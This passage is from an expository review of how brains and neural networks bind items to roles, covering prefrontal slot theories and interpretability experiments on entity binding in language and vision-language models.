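The equation describes a memory at rest. To act on it, the monkey has to use the first place, then the second, then the third. Whittington and colleagues explain this with structured slots, which are subspace slots whose contents move from one to another in a pattern that fits the task. Here is a simple version for the sequence 5, 2, 6, in which the rest of the network reads only slot 1:

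| Step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 5 appears | 5 | – | – | – |
| Place 2 appears | 2 | 5 | – | – |
| Place 6 appears | 6 | 2 | 5 | – |
| First response | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Second response | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Third response | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

At every step, each item moves to the next slot, and the item in slot 3 returns to slot 1. One fixed linear map can do this whatever the slots contain, as in Smolensky's treatment of lists. The roles are now relative to the present, so during recall slot 1 holds the item due now, whichever item came first in the sequence.

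Different tasks need different layouts of slots. *How to build cognitive maps* (Whittington, 2024), a talk on the theory, describes slots arranged as a grid for navigation on a grid. Suppose an animal sees A, steps east and sees B. The step moves A into the slot for "one place west". If the animal then steps back, A returns to the slot that the network reads, so the network can predict that the animal will see A again.

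The theory also covers an experiment by Panichello and Buschman (2021), in which monkeys held two colours in memory until a cue told them which one to report. Before the cue, the prefrontal cortex kept the two items on orthogonal axes. Afterwards, the representation of the chosen item rotated into a subspace that was the same whichever item was chosen. Whittington treats the cue as an instruction to move that item into the slot for output. This would keep the items separate during storage while allowing a single readout to work for either one.

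However, orthogonality before the cue may be uninteresting. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* (2023) found it even in untrained networks, because the two items arrived through separate input channels. The rotation into a common subspace appeared after training, but only when the cue reliably indicated the relevant item. The input-channel explanation applies less to the monkeys that remembered sequences, because any of the six places could occur at any rank.

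A distinctive prediction of moving slots is that some neurons should fire at a fixed lag after a particular step in a task. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, found such cells in the medial frontal cortex of mice. The mice learned many tasks with the same structure, a sequence of goals, and could use that structure on the first trial of a new task. Most of the neurons tracked progress towards the next goal, and some of these fired only at a fixed lag from one step of the sequence. The slots also appear to be linked. According to *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, correlations between the neurons reflected the structure of the task even when the mice were resting.

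These slots may hold plans rather than memories. The monkeys had to look at every place they remembered, so a record of past targets and a plan for future eye movements would have the same contents. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* simulates their task as inferring a plan and then holding it in memory. In either case, the brain has to bind each place to its position in the sequence.

### Do trained networks learn these slots?

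Whittington reports that recurrent networks learn structured slots when trained to recall lists, recall the item from a fixed number of steps ago, or navigate along a line or a grid. For the navigation tasks, decoders could recover the predicted contents of each slot at every step. This is a stricter test than ordinary decoding because the theory specifies which item each slot should hold as the contents move. A stronger test would be to replace the contents of one slot and check that only the matching later response changes.

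*Brain-like Slot Representation for Sequence Working Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) trained standard networks on a sequence task and obtained two types of solution. One stored each item in a fixed subspace, or slot, while the other stored items in subspaces that changed over time. Only the fixed slots carried over directly to sequences of new lengths. The monkeys' code resembles the first type in this respect, since decoders for two-place sequences worked on three-place ones and vice versa. But those decoders used activity from the delay period, when the code was stable. The code was different while the monkeys watched the targets and while they responded. Subspaces that change over time would produce such differences, but so would many other processes.

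Network size also matters, since the smallest networks that Csordás and colleagues trained used the onion code rather than separate subspaces. A brain has many neurons, so it can probably hold a handful of items in separate subspaces.

Separate subspaces don't always help either. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports recordings in which animals did better on a two-tone task when the medial prefrontal cortex used more similar subspaces for its memories at different stages of a trial. This is consistent with the results on sequences, because a network that needs only one memory at a time can reuse one subspace and one readout without risking swaps.

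### Moving the memory or moving the address

Whittington and colleagues argue that the prefrontal algorithm is mathematically equivalent to one the hippocampus uses to remember events. In the hippocampal model, one network tracks the current location, while another uses the strengths of its synapses to store what the animal found there.

A simplified version shows how the two can be equivalent. Let g_j be the vector for location j and x_j the vector for what was there. As in linear attention, the synapses hold M = Σ_j x_j g_jᵀ, and the current location's vector is the query. If a step changes the location vector from g to Ag, then recall at the new location gives

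M(Ag) = (MA)g

The hippocampal model keeps each memory in place and changes the address, while the prefrontal model keeps the address fixed and moves the memory. Storing 100 numbers for each of nine locations takes 900 units with activity slots. Storing them in synapses takes 900 connections but only 109 units, 100 for the contents and nine for the location. However, the synapses must change for every new memory, whereas activity slots can hold new memories without synaptic changes.

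The hippocampus may avoid interference between overlapping addresses by giving each event its own address. In chickadees, which remember where they have hidden food, hippocampal neurons produce a distinctive pattern, or "barcode", for each hiding event. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* shows that random recurrent connections can generate such patterns.

The division between the two regions may not be so clear. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The synaptic correlates of serial position effects in sequential working memory*, built a network that holds a sequence in temporary changes to its synapses, and it too reproduces the serial position effects found in experiments. Errors in recall therefore can't show whether a sequence is held in activity or in synapses. Xie and colleagues recorded stable patterns during the delay, which favour activity, but they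 note that their results don't rule out an additional code in the precise timing of neural firing.

### Who acted, and on whom

The best-known evidence for separate places in the human brain comes from language. In *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, Frankland and Greene (2015) scanned people with functional MRI while they read sentences such as "the baby kicked the grandfather". Activity in the left mid-superior temporal cortex distinguished such sentences from their reversals. In a second experiment, patterns in one part of this region carried information about who acted, and patterns in a neighbouring part carried information about who was acted on. They compare the two parts to a computer's data registers.

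This arrangement differs from the monkeys' shared population, but the method is also much coarser. Functional MRI pools the activity of a great many neurons at each point, so failing to decode the person acted on from the first part doesn't prove that its neurons carry no information about that role. If the parts really are registers, briefly disrupting the first should impair people's grasp of who acted but not of who was acted on.

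The two parts would also not be enough for a sentence with two agents. The brain might process one clause at a time and move the result elsewhere. Research on how the brain represents the meaning of whole sentences has only just begun, according to *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production*. Recordings during two-clause sentences could show whether the brain represents both agents in one place at the same time, in one place at different times, or in different subspaces.

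## How language models link entities to attributes across a text

A transformer that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" computes a separate vector at every token. This keeps Pete, jam, Ann and pie from mixing, but it doesn't record that Ann goes with pie. A token in these models can take in information only from earlier tokens, so the vector at the first "pie" can contain information about Ann, but the vector at "Ann" can't contain information about pie.

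### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds a binding vector to each member of a pair. In the example, the four tokens would hold:

- Pete + e₁ and jam + a₁
- Ann + e₂ and pie + a₂

The model must be able to match the two binding vectors for a pair, such as e₂ and a₂, but they don't have to be identical. To identify who loves pie, it selects the person whose binding vector matches the one on "pie".

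Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b with two-sentence texts, such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" followed by a similar sentence about Bob and Thailand. Each text was followed by a question about one person's city. They first replaced the vectors at one country's token with those for a different country from another text. The model then connected the new country with the same person, and its answer about the other person stayed the same. Next, they altered the position information for the two names until each appeared to be in the other's place. The answers hardly changed, so the link doesn't depend on where the tokens are.

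Finally, they swapped only the binding vectors. Averaged over many texts, the difference between the vectors at the second country and those at the first leaves a₂ − a₁, because the countries themselves cancel out. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their tags. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answers:

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
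|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing, since two edits that each reverse the answers cancel out when combined.

Binding vectors also carry over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the binding vectors from texts with three pairs, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). They then added vectors from other tasks. Those from a task about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors, but those from short biographies restored it only to 47%. The model used a different mechanism for one question-answering task. When two pairs had nearly the same binding vectors, the model did little better than chance at telling them apart.

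### Codes for order of mention

The tags seem largely to encode the order in which entities appear. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama 2 lists of seven objects in boxes. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers, the vectors for the box named in the question were ordered along one direction by the box's place in the list, regardless of its letter.

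They then pushed the vector for Box Z along that direction. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps, the map. After the third step, the answer should have been the fourth object, a coat, but it was still the map. Each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can fall short of the next range or jump over it.

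Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that three language models counted facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When a question was about someone like Carol, the vector at the question's last token was closer to the usual pattern for a second fact than for a third in at least 96% of cases in each model.

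Zhou also measured how this vector changes, on average, when the question switches from one fact to another. Adding that average change to a question about a new list of four facts, with other names and foods, redirected the answer to a different fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did.

A single count isn't enough when each entity has several attributes. In "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm. Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin", each city needs one tag for the person and another for the relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found both tags at the city's token, as coordinates on a grid. Austin is in the cell for person 2 and relation 1, and Berlin is in the cell for person 2 and relation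 2. When they moved a city's vector across the grid, the model's preference for that city was strongest in its original cell and faded with distance.

### Addresses and pointers

The tags have to guide retrieval somehow. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a pattern they call a lookback. Applied to the example, it has four steps:

1. While reading, the model gives Ann and pie the order code "second".
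2. One copy of the code sits at Ann's token, next to the word itself. The copy is an address and the word is its payload.
3. When the question mentions pie, another copy of the code reaches the final token, where it acts as a pointer.
4. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses, finds the match and brings "Ann" to the final token.

Kriete and colleagues' model of the prefrontal cortex also used pointers to handle new fillers. Its addresses had a format fixed in advance, whereas the language model learns its addresses in ordinary training.

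Prakash and colleagues worked with stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model then has to say what one character believes a container holds, which takes two lookbacks. The first uses the order codes of the character and the container to find the order code of the drink, and the second uses that code to find the drink.

The researchers' best evidence for a pointer comes from an experiment on pairs of stories, in which the model gives an answer that is wrong for both. Suppose the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. The second story mentions different drinks, and the correct answer is tea, the first one mentioned. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the second story into the first. If that vector already contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only a pointer to the first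 drink, the model should output "beer".

In Llama-3-70B, copying the vector at any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore looks up the drink between layers 52 and 56. Until then, its final token holds only a pointer.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they can't know which question will follow a text. Leaving addresses next to potentially useful words is easier than working out every possible answer in advance. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also found that models reread a binding when they need it. Its texts described two entities, each with a real colour and a painted one. At one entity's token, a probe recovered that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler.

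### How a transformer learns to follow variables

Large language models have already learned to bind variables by the time researchers study them. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied how this ability develops during training in a transformer with 38 million parameters. They trained it on 17-line programs containing lines such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and it had to give the value of the variable named in the last line. To find the value of z, the network has to trace it to q, then to b, then to 8. The chains had up to four steps, and the other lines were irrelevant to the answer.

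The network's accuracy rose in two sudden jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| up to 800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | about 56% | The answer is often the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | How to follow the chain |

The second strategy worked fairly well because the number at the start of a long chain tends to appear near the top of the program.

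Wu and colleagues studied how the trained network follows a chain by changing the 8 to another digit and copying vectors from the altered program into the original. The digit moved along the chain from "8" to the b in q = b, then to the q in z = q, and then to the question. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network represents a value in much the same way at each step. In four-step chains, the researchers lost track of the digit after the second assignment, so the experiment doesn't fully explain the longest chains.

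The network kept its early shortcut of taking the answer from the program's first line. When the answer was on that line, the first layers still moved the digit directly to the end of the program. The general method overrode the shortcut only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. A model can therefore have a systematic way of binding variables and still answer many questions without it.

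Wu and colleagues also found that the token on the right of each equals sign holds the value in one subspace and the name of the variable on the left in another. Swapping only the value's subspace between programs had the predicted effect on the answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name's did so 87% of the time.

### Position, word or direct pointer

Order codes are enough for two clauses, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that they become unreliable in longer lists. They identified three mechanisms that models combine, and the example of Pete and Ann is theirs:

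- The positional mechanism notes that pie was in the second clause and returns the person from that clause.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word "pie" itself to find its partner.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from Ann's token and leads back to it.

Answering "Who loves pie?" requires something like the reflexive mechanism. Ann's token comes before "pie", so it can't carry that word as a label for the lexical mechanism to find. Instead, the first "pie" token receives a pointer to Ann. The "pie" token in the question copies that pointer and passes it to the final token, which uses it to retrieve "Ann". When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the queried word to its earlier occurrence and the token right after that occurrence, accuracy on questions of this form fell to 6%. "What does Ann love?" doesn't need the reflexive mechanism, because "pie" comes after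 "Ann" and its token can carry "Ann" as a label.

Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same word. To separate them, the researchers paired texts like these:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Counterfactual: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They copied the final token's vector from the counterfactual text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different word:

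| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second clause | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the token "pie" | pie |
| None (the copy has no effect) | – | tea |

The model would also answer "pie" if the copied vector already contained the retrieved word. To rule this out, they changed the counterfactual answer to "cod", which doesn't occur in the original text. The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So the vector held a pointer at the earlier layer, and the original text contained nothing for it to point to.

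### Blurred positions in long lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this test on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. They tested two of the models on the full set of ten tasks, which also covered Python dictionaries and laboratory experiments. The pattern was much the same across models and tasks.

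In lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer when the copied vector specified the first or last clause. In the middle of the list, it accounted for about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the remaining answers came from clauses close to the specified one, as if the model encoded position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the first item in a clause, and the lexical mechanism when it asked for the last.

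The blur increased with the number of clauses, and a probe also found it harder to tell the middle order codes apart. Zhou's geometric explanation is that the codes for later facts crowd together. Suppose two codes are a distance d apart and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The probability that noise pushes one code past the midpoint towards the other is the probability that a normally distributed value falls more than d/(2σ) standard deviations above its mean. This is 2.3% when the codes are 4σ apart and 16% when they are 2σ apart, so halving the distance in this case makes confusion about seven times as likely.

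The 20% figure measures how much influence position has when the researchers force the mechanisms to disagree, not how accurate the model is. In ordinary text the mechanisms agree, and the two precise ones can correct imprecise information about position. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other mechanisms, the model consistently gave the answer that those two mechanisms shared.

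Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results also qualify Zhou's conclusion that models find a fact by its order and not by the name in the question. Zhou's lists were short, and the vectors came from texts with other names, so a lexical or reflexive signal from those texts would have nothing to match in the new one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely on position alone in that situation.

### A formula for the mixture

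To check whether the three mechanisms are enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the model's preference for the item in clause i. If the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select clauses p, l and r, the score is

Y_i = w × (bell curve around p, at i) + (w_l if i = l) + (w_r if i = r)

The bell curve's width depends on p, so position can be precise at the ends of the list and vague in the middle. Vectors were copied in lists of 20 clauses for all 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. The weights were fitted to the results, with some combinations set aside for testing.

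The table compares the formula's predicted probabilities with Gemma 2 2B's on the music task. A score of 1 means that they are identical:

| Formula | Question about the first item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
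| No reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every clause equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The "95% agreement" that the researchers report is the full formula's average of 0.95. It measures the similarity between two sets of averaged probabilities, not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts. Using exact position alone does worse than treating every clause as equally likely, because it puts most of the probability on a single clause, which is often the wrong one.

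The formula adds the three signals, although they also affect each other. For example, the lexical signal is stronger when it selects a clause near the one the positional signal selects, and weaker when it selects a clause near the one the reflexive signal selects.

With about 10,000 tokens of unrelated sentences added between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list apart from the first clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

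### Position encoding changes the balance

All nine of those models encode position by rotating keys and queries in every layer. Many newer models encode position differently from layer to layer, and some don't encode it in the layers that can attend to the whole text. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the same test to 22 models, nine of which have such hybrid designs.

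Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 conventional models, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism did in each of the nine hybrids. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma 4 2B. The lowest positional share among the conventional models, about 37%, was only slightly above the highest among the hybrids, about 35%.

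These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models trained with the same settings. Restricting some layers to nearby tokens didn't make the models less positional. Removing position encoding from the remaining layers as well cut the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.30 to 0.14.

The hybrid design with no position encoding in its long-range layers was better at retrieving several relevant items from a long text but worse at distinguishing similar keys. Its difficulty with similar keys makes sense if it relies more on words than on position, because two nearly identical keys are hard to tell apart by content, even when they are far apart in the list.

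### Left and right in images

A vision-language model faces the same task when it must identify which colour is to the left of a green square. Its vision encoder turns each image patch into a vector, and a language model processes these vectors along with the words of the question. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied five such models using images of three objects in a row or column.

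They found an order code at the final token here too. Suppose the correct answer for one image is red, the colour of its leftmost square, and the correct answer for another is black, the colour of its rightmost square. When they copied the final token's vector from the second image's run into the first image's run at layers 20 to 22 of Qwen2-VL-7B, the model answered "blue", the colour of the rightmost square in the first image. When they copied it at layer 23 or later, the model answered "black".

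Most of the order information came from the vision encoder, and it extended into the background. A probe trained to read an object's place in the row from that object's patches also gave consistent answers for empty background patches in strips lined up with the objects. Swapping the whole strips containing the left and right squares reliably changed the model's answer, but swapping only the patches that contained the squares did not.

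Cui and colleagues then removed this information by replacing each square's vectors with those of the same square alone in the centre of an image, and the background's vectors with those of an empty image. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance. Swapping just the squares' vectors now reversed the answers, but only when done in the middle layers, so the language model had evidently formed its own order codes as a backup.

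Adding the probe's directions to every patch of ordinary photographs also raised accuracy on questions about left, right, above and below, from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 72% for Gemma-3-4B. Adding random directions raised accuracy only to 65% and 57%. The researchers chose the strength of the edit separately for each question, which inflates these figures, but accuracy still improved when they chose it using other images. It isn't obvious why the edit works, because adding the same vectors to every patch can't by itself mark one object as left of another.

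### Slots for the words, overlapping codes for the links

Each word in a text occupies its own slot. When a text links two people to different countries, replacing the model's vectors at one country's token changes its answer about one person but not the other, as the slot account predicts.

The order codes behave more like overlapping role vectors. Every token's code uses the same few directions of the residual stream, and neighbouring codes are similar, so the model confuses neighbours more often as the list grows. The confusion arises when the model compares a pointer with many similar addresses. This isn't quite the interference of a superposed code, because each token in these simple lists needs only one code for its place.

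Nothing in Feng and Steinhardt's scheme multiplies a word by its tag. Addition is enough because each word has its own token, which keeps word and tag together. If a model added all the tagged words of the example into one vector, the total would be

Pete + jam + Ann + pie + e₁ + a₁ + e₂ + a₂

and "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" would have the same total.

The lexical mechanism needs a little more than this, because the token for "pie" has to carry "Ann" as a label that can be distinguished from the word "pie" itself. Wu and colleagues' network handles the same problem by storing a variable's name and its value in separate subspaces. That works for one pair per token, but a token that carries both Pete's food and Ann's also needs a way to record which food belongs to whom.

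## How many bindings one vector carries in language and image models

A language model can often manage with one binding per token, because attention at later tokens can read from each word's own position, but some of its vectors hold more. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave 10,000 texts, each describing eight characters, to the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Each description took four sentences and implied one of 15 traits, such as calm, brave or organised. The researchers recorded the residual stream in layer 45 of 64 at the end of each sentence and tried to read the traits of all the characters described so far from it.

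### The multi-slot probe

An ordinary linear probe for "calm" looks for a single direction. But a model might use one direction for "the current character is calm" and another for "the previous character was calm". Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a probe with several linear classifiers, which they call slots, and a router for each character that chooses among them. If h is the vector at some token, the probe predicts a character's trait in three steps:

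1. The character's router R turns h into a weight for each slot: α = softmax(R h).
2. The classifier in each slot k gives every trait a score: z_k = W_k h.
3. The probe adds up the scores, weighted by α, and a second softmax turns the totals into probabilities for the 15 traits.

Training fits the routers and classifiers together, without specifying what each slot should read. One slot specialised in the character being described (the current-entity slot) and another in the character described before it (the prior-entity slot). The same two slots appeared when the user and the model took turns describing characters.

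The table shows how often the probe named the right trait, averaged over all sentences and all characters described up to that point:

| Slots in the probe | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |

These averages look low because most of the predictions are about characters from further back in the text. Each text gives 144 combinations of a sentence and a character, of which 32 involve the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that got both characters right would score about 46%. The measured scores for one and two slots are close to these figures, so a vector reliably carries the traits of roughly two characters. The first character's trait also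 remains readable late in the text, while the others become harder to read.

Lack of space probably doesn't explain the limit. By the formula for random superposed codes, a vector of 1,000 numbers could hold about 38 traits, each from a list of 15, with 99% of lookups correct, and Qwen3-32B's residual stream is several times longer. The stream also carries much other information, but a model that can look back at a character's own tokens has little need to keep copying old traits forward.

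### How different are the two slots?

The classifier weights for the two slots have a correlation of only 0.11, and Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the slots are largely orthogonal, which would make them subspace slots. But the weights are readout directions, which can differ from the activity patterns they detect. In the earlier example with overlapping roles, subject and object had a similarity of 0.6, yet their exact unbinding vectors, [1, −0.75] and [0, 1.25], have a similarity of −0.6. Training a probe can change its weights in the same way if it reduces interference from the other character. Comparing the average activity patterns for each trait in each slot would test orthogonality more directly.

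Bogdan and Lindsey also compared the similarities between traits in the current-entity slot with those in the prior-entity slot. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of just 0.34, so the prior-entity slot isn't simply a rotated copy of the current-entity slot. This counts against a plain tensor product of trait and slot, in which two traits would be equally similar in every slot, but not against a tensor product followed by a linear map, which can distort similarities.

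Suppose calm = [1, 0], patient = [0.8, 0.6] and brave = [0, 1]. Patient is closer to calm (cosine similarity 0.8) than to brave (0.6). If the map doubles the second number in the prior-entity slot only, patient becomes [0.8, 1.2] in that slot. Its similarity to calm falls to 0.55 and its similarity to brave rises to 0.83, even though both slots get their patterns from the same three trait vectors.

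The low correlation is therefore consistent with both shared trait vectors and atomic features such as "previous character is calm". To distinguish them, researchers could learn a linear map from one slot's patterns to the other's using some traits, and test it on the rest. They would need many more than 15 traits, because a linear map can turn any 15 linearly independent vectors into any other 15.

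### Information that is present but not used

To see whether the model uses the prior-entity slot, Bogdan and Lindsey used short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny", with six characters in each. They changed what Bob's tokens recorded about Alice, or made similar changes elsewhere in the list, and measured whether the model's answer shifted:

| Question | Effect of changing prior-entity information |
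|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Shifts the answer |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | Shifts the answer |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | None |

For the question about order, the researchers swapped Alice and Carol in a second copy of the list and patched in the vectors of the characters who came next. The model became more likely to name the character who followed Alice in the second copy. Patching the attention keys had a larger effect than patching the values, which suggests that the model attends to a token marked "the previous character is Alice".

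The question about opposites needed a different method, because patching could also have carried over a conflict that the model had already detected. Subtracting the average pattern for "the previous character is tall" at the word "cool" and adding the one for "the previous character is uncool" shifted the model towards reporting a conflict, and the reverse edit had the opposite effect. The edit worked on the input to the nonlinear layers between the attention layers, but not on the keys and values, so those layers apparently compare the two characters' traits within a single vector.

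For the last two questions, the model relied on Alice's own tokens. Changing her trait there altered the answers, while changing the copy on Bob's tokens did not, even though a probe could read that copy. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports a similar result for names. The words around a name help a model copy it later, but generally by guiding attention to the name rather than storing it.

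Wrong answers are ambiguous for the same reason, as Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, show with a simple formula. Suppose a model retains a binding with probability s, can access a retained binding with probability a, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability b. Its accuracy is then

b + (1 − b) × s × a

With b = 0.04, a model scores 52% whether it loses half its bindings or keeps them all but can access only half.

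Ravulapalli and Chadha measured recall across a whole context rather than from a single vector. They gave models lists of names and tasks, followed by unrelated text, and tested whether errors were more likely when the names had similar vectors. After they controlled for each name's position in the list, vector similarity added almost nothing to their predictions of errors in any of seven models. Interference between names therefore doesn't seem to explain these errors.

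### Two bindings on one word

Some sentences seem to require two bindings at one token. Bogdan and Lindsey's example is "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." In each sentence, the object follows the same two names and two verbs. If the model just added the names and verbs to the object's vector, "food" and "drinks" would receive the same total, which is another case of the superposition catastrophe.

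Bogdan and Lindsey made 100 such texts and had models complete four sentences about each, such as "Bob is the one who prepares". The model had to choose between the two objects, so guessing gives 50%. A model that stores only one of the two bindings for each object can complete two of the four sentences correctly and guess the other two, which gives 75% on average. They therefore don't count scores of 75% or lower as success.

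Qwen3-32B barely beat chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. Bogdan and Lindsey report that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 struggled too. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. There seem to be no published results for newer models.

Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob" than on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". In the first sentence, the model can attach each verb to a separate name token. This supports the idea that models have trouble holding two bindings at one token. However, the second sentence also uses a rarer construction than either alternative, and unfamiliar grammar could explain part of the gap.

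The models had to answer immediately. With room to reason, a model could rewrite the sentence as two simple ones and avoid the problem.

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways in which the successful models might do it:

- They could form one vector for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", and add both to the vector at "food". This would be a superposed code.
- They could put Alice and "prepares" in one subspace slot at "food", and Bob and "consumes" in another.
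- They could keep one binding at "food" and the other at the full stop, which would be separate places.

Patching the vector at "food" alone would help identify the third option, since only one of the two answers should then change. Outside researchers can't do this with Claude or Gemini, so they would need an open-weight model that passes the test.

### What an image's summary vector holds

A vision transformer often has a summary token in addition to its patch vectors, and this token's vector has to represent the whole scene. Huang and colleagues measured the binding information in both kinds of vector, which is information about which combinations of features are present.

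They used images of coloured shapes. Each image contained six of eight possible colours, six of eight possible shapes, and 18 of the 36 objects that these can form, at random locations. Identifying the 18 objects takes 39.9 bits, of which 7 specify which colours and shapes occur. Huang and colleagues trained probes to say which objects were present, and calculated the information from the probes' errors. A better probe might find more, so the estimates are best read as minimums. These are the results for the vision model DINOv2:

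| Vectors and readout | Binding information | Share of the total | Share after removing feature information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token, quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Patch tokens, attention and quadratic | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The quadratic probe can multiply pairs of numbers in the vector, while the linear probe can only add them with fixed weights. The last column excludes anything a probe could have learned from a list of the colours and shapes in the image.

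The 0.8% figure probably understates what a linear readout can do, because Huang and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the roughly 5.4 bits of feature information that a quadratic probe recovers. A linear probe recovers only 2.6 bits of feature information. Subtracting that instead leaves 3.1 bits, or about 9%, which is still far below the quadratic result.

### Why the linear readout fails

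If the summary token held the sum of colour ⊗ shape over all objects, a linear probe should do well. The eight colours and eight shapes form 64 products, and if these are linearly independent in the summary vector, a fixed weighted sum of the vector's entries can detect a red square exactly. The poor linear readout is therefore evidence against a direct product of colour and shape. Noise could weaken the linear readout, but it would probably weaken the quadratic one too.

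Huang and colleagues also restricted the quadratic probe to one projection for each colour and one for each shape. To detect a red square, the probe computed the inner product of the summary vector's "red" and "square" projections. It still found about 15.5 bits, compared with 17.9 without the restriction. They interpret this to mean that the summary vector encodes conjunctions of colour and shape.

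The same probe would also work if the model bound colours and shapes to places rather than to each other. This resembles the firing-phase code, in which a word and its grammatical role share a phase. For a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, the code would be

(red + square) ⊗ left + (blue + circle) ⊗ right

With left = [1, 0] and right = [0, 1], unbinding red and unbinding square both give [1, 0]. The inner product of the two results is 1, so there is a red square. Unbinding circle gives [0, 1], whose inner product with the result for red is 0, so there is no red circle.

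No linear probe can reliably distinguish a scene with a red square and a blue circle from one with a red circle and a blue square if the objects can be on either side. Averaged over both arrangements, each kind of scene has all four features at half strength on each side, so a linear probe's average output would be the same for both.

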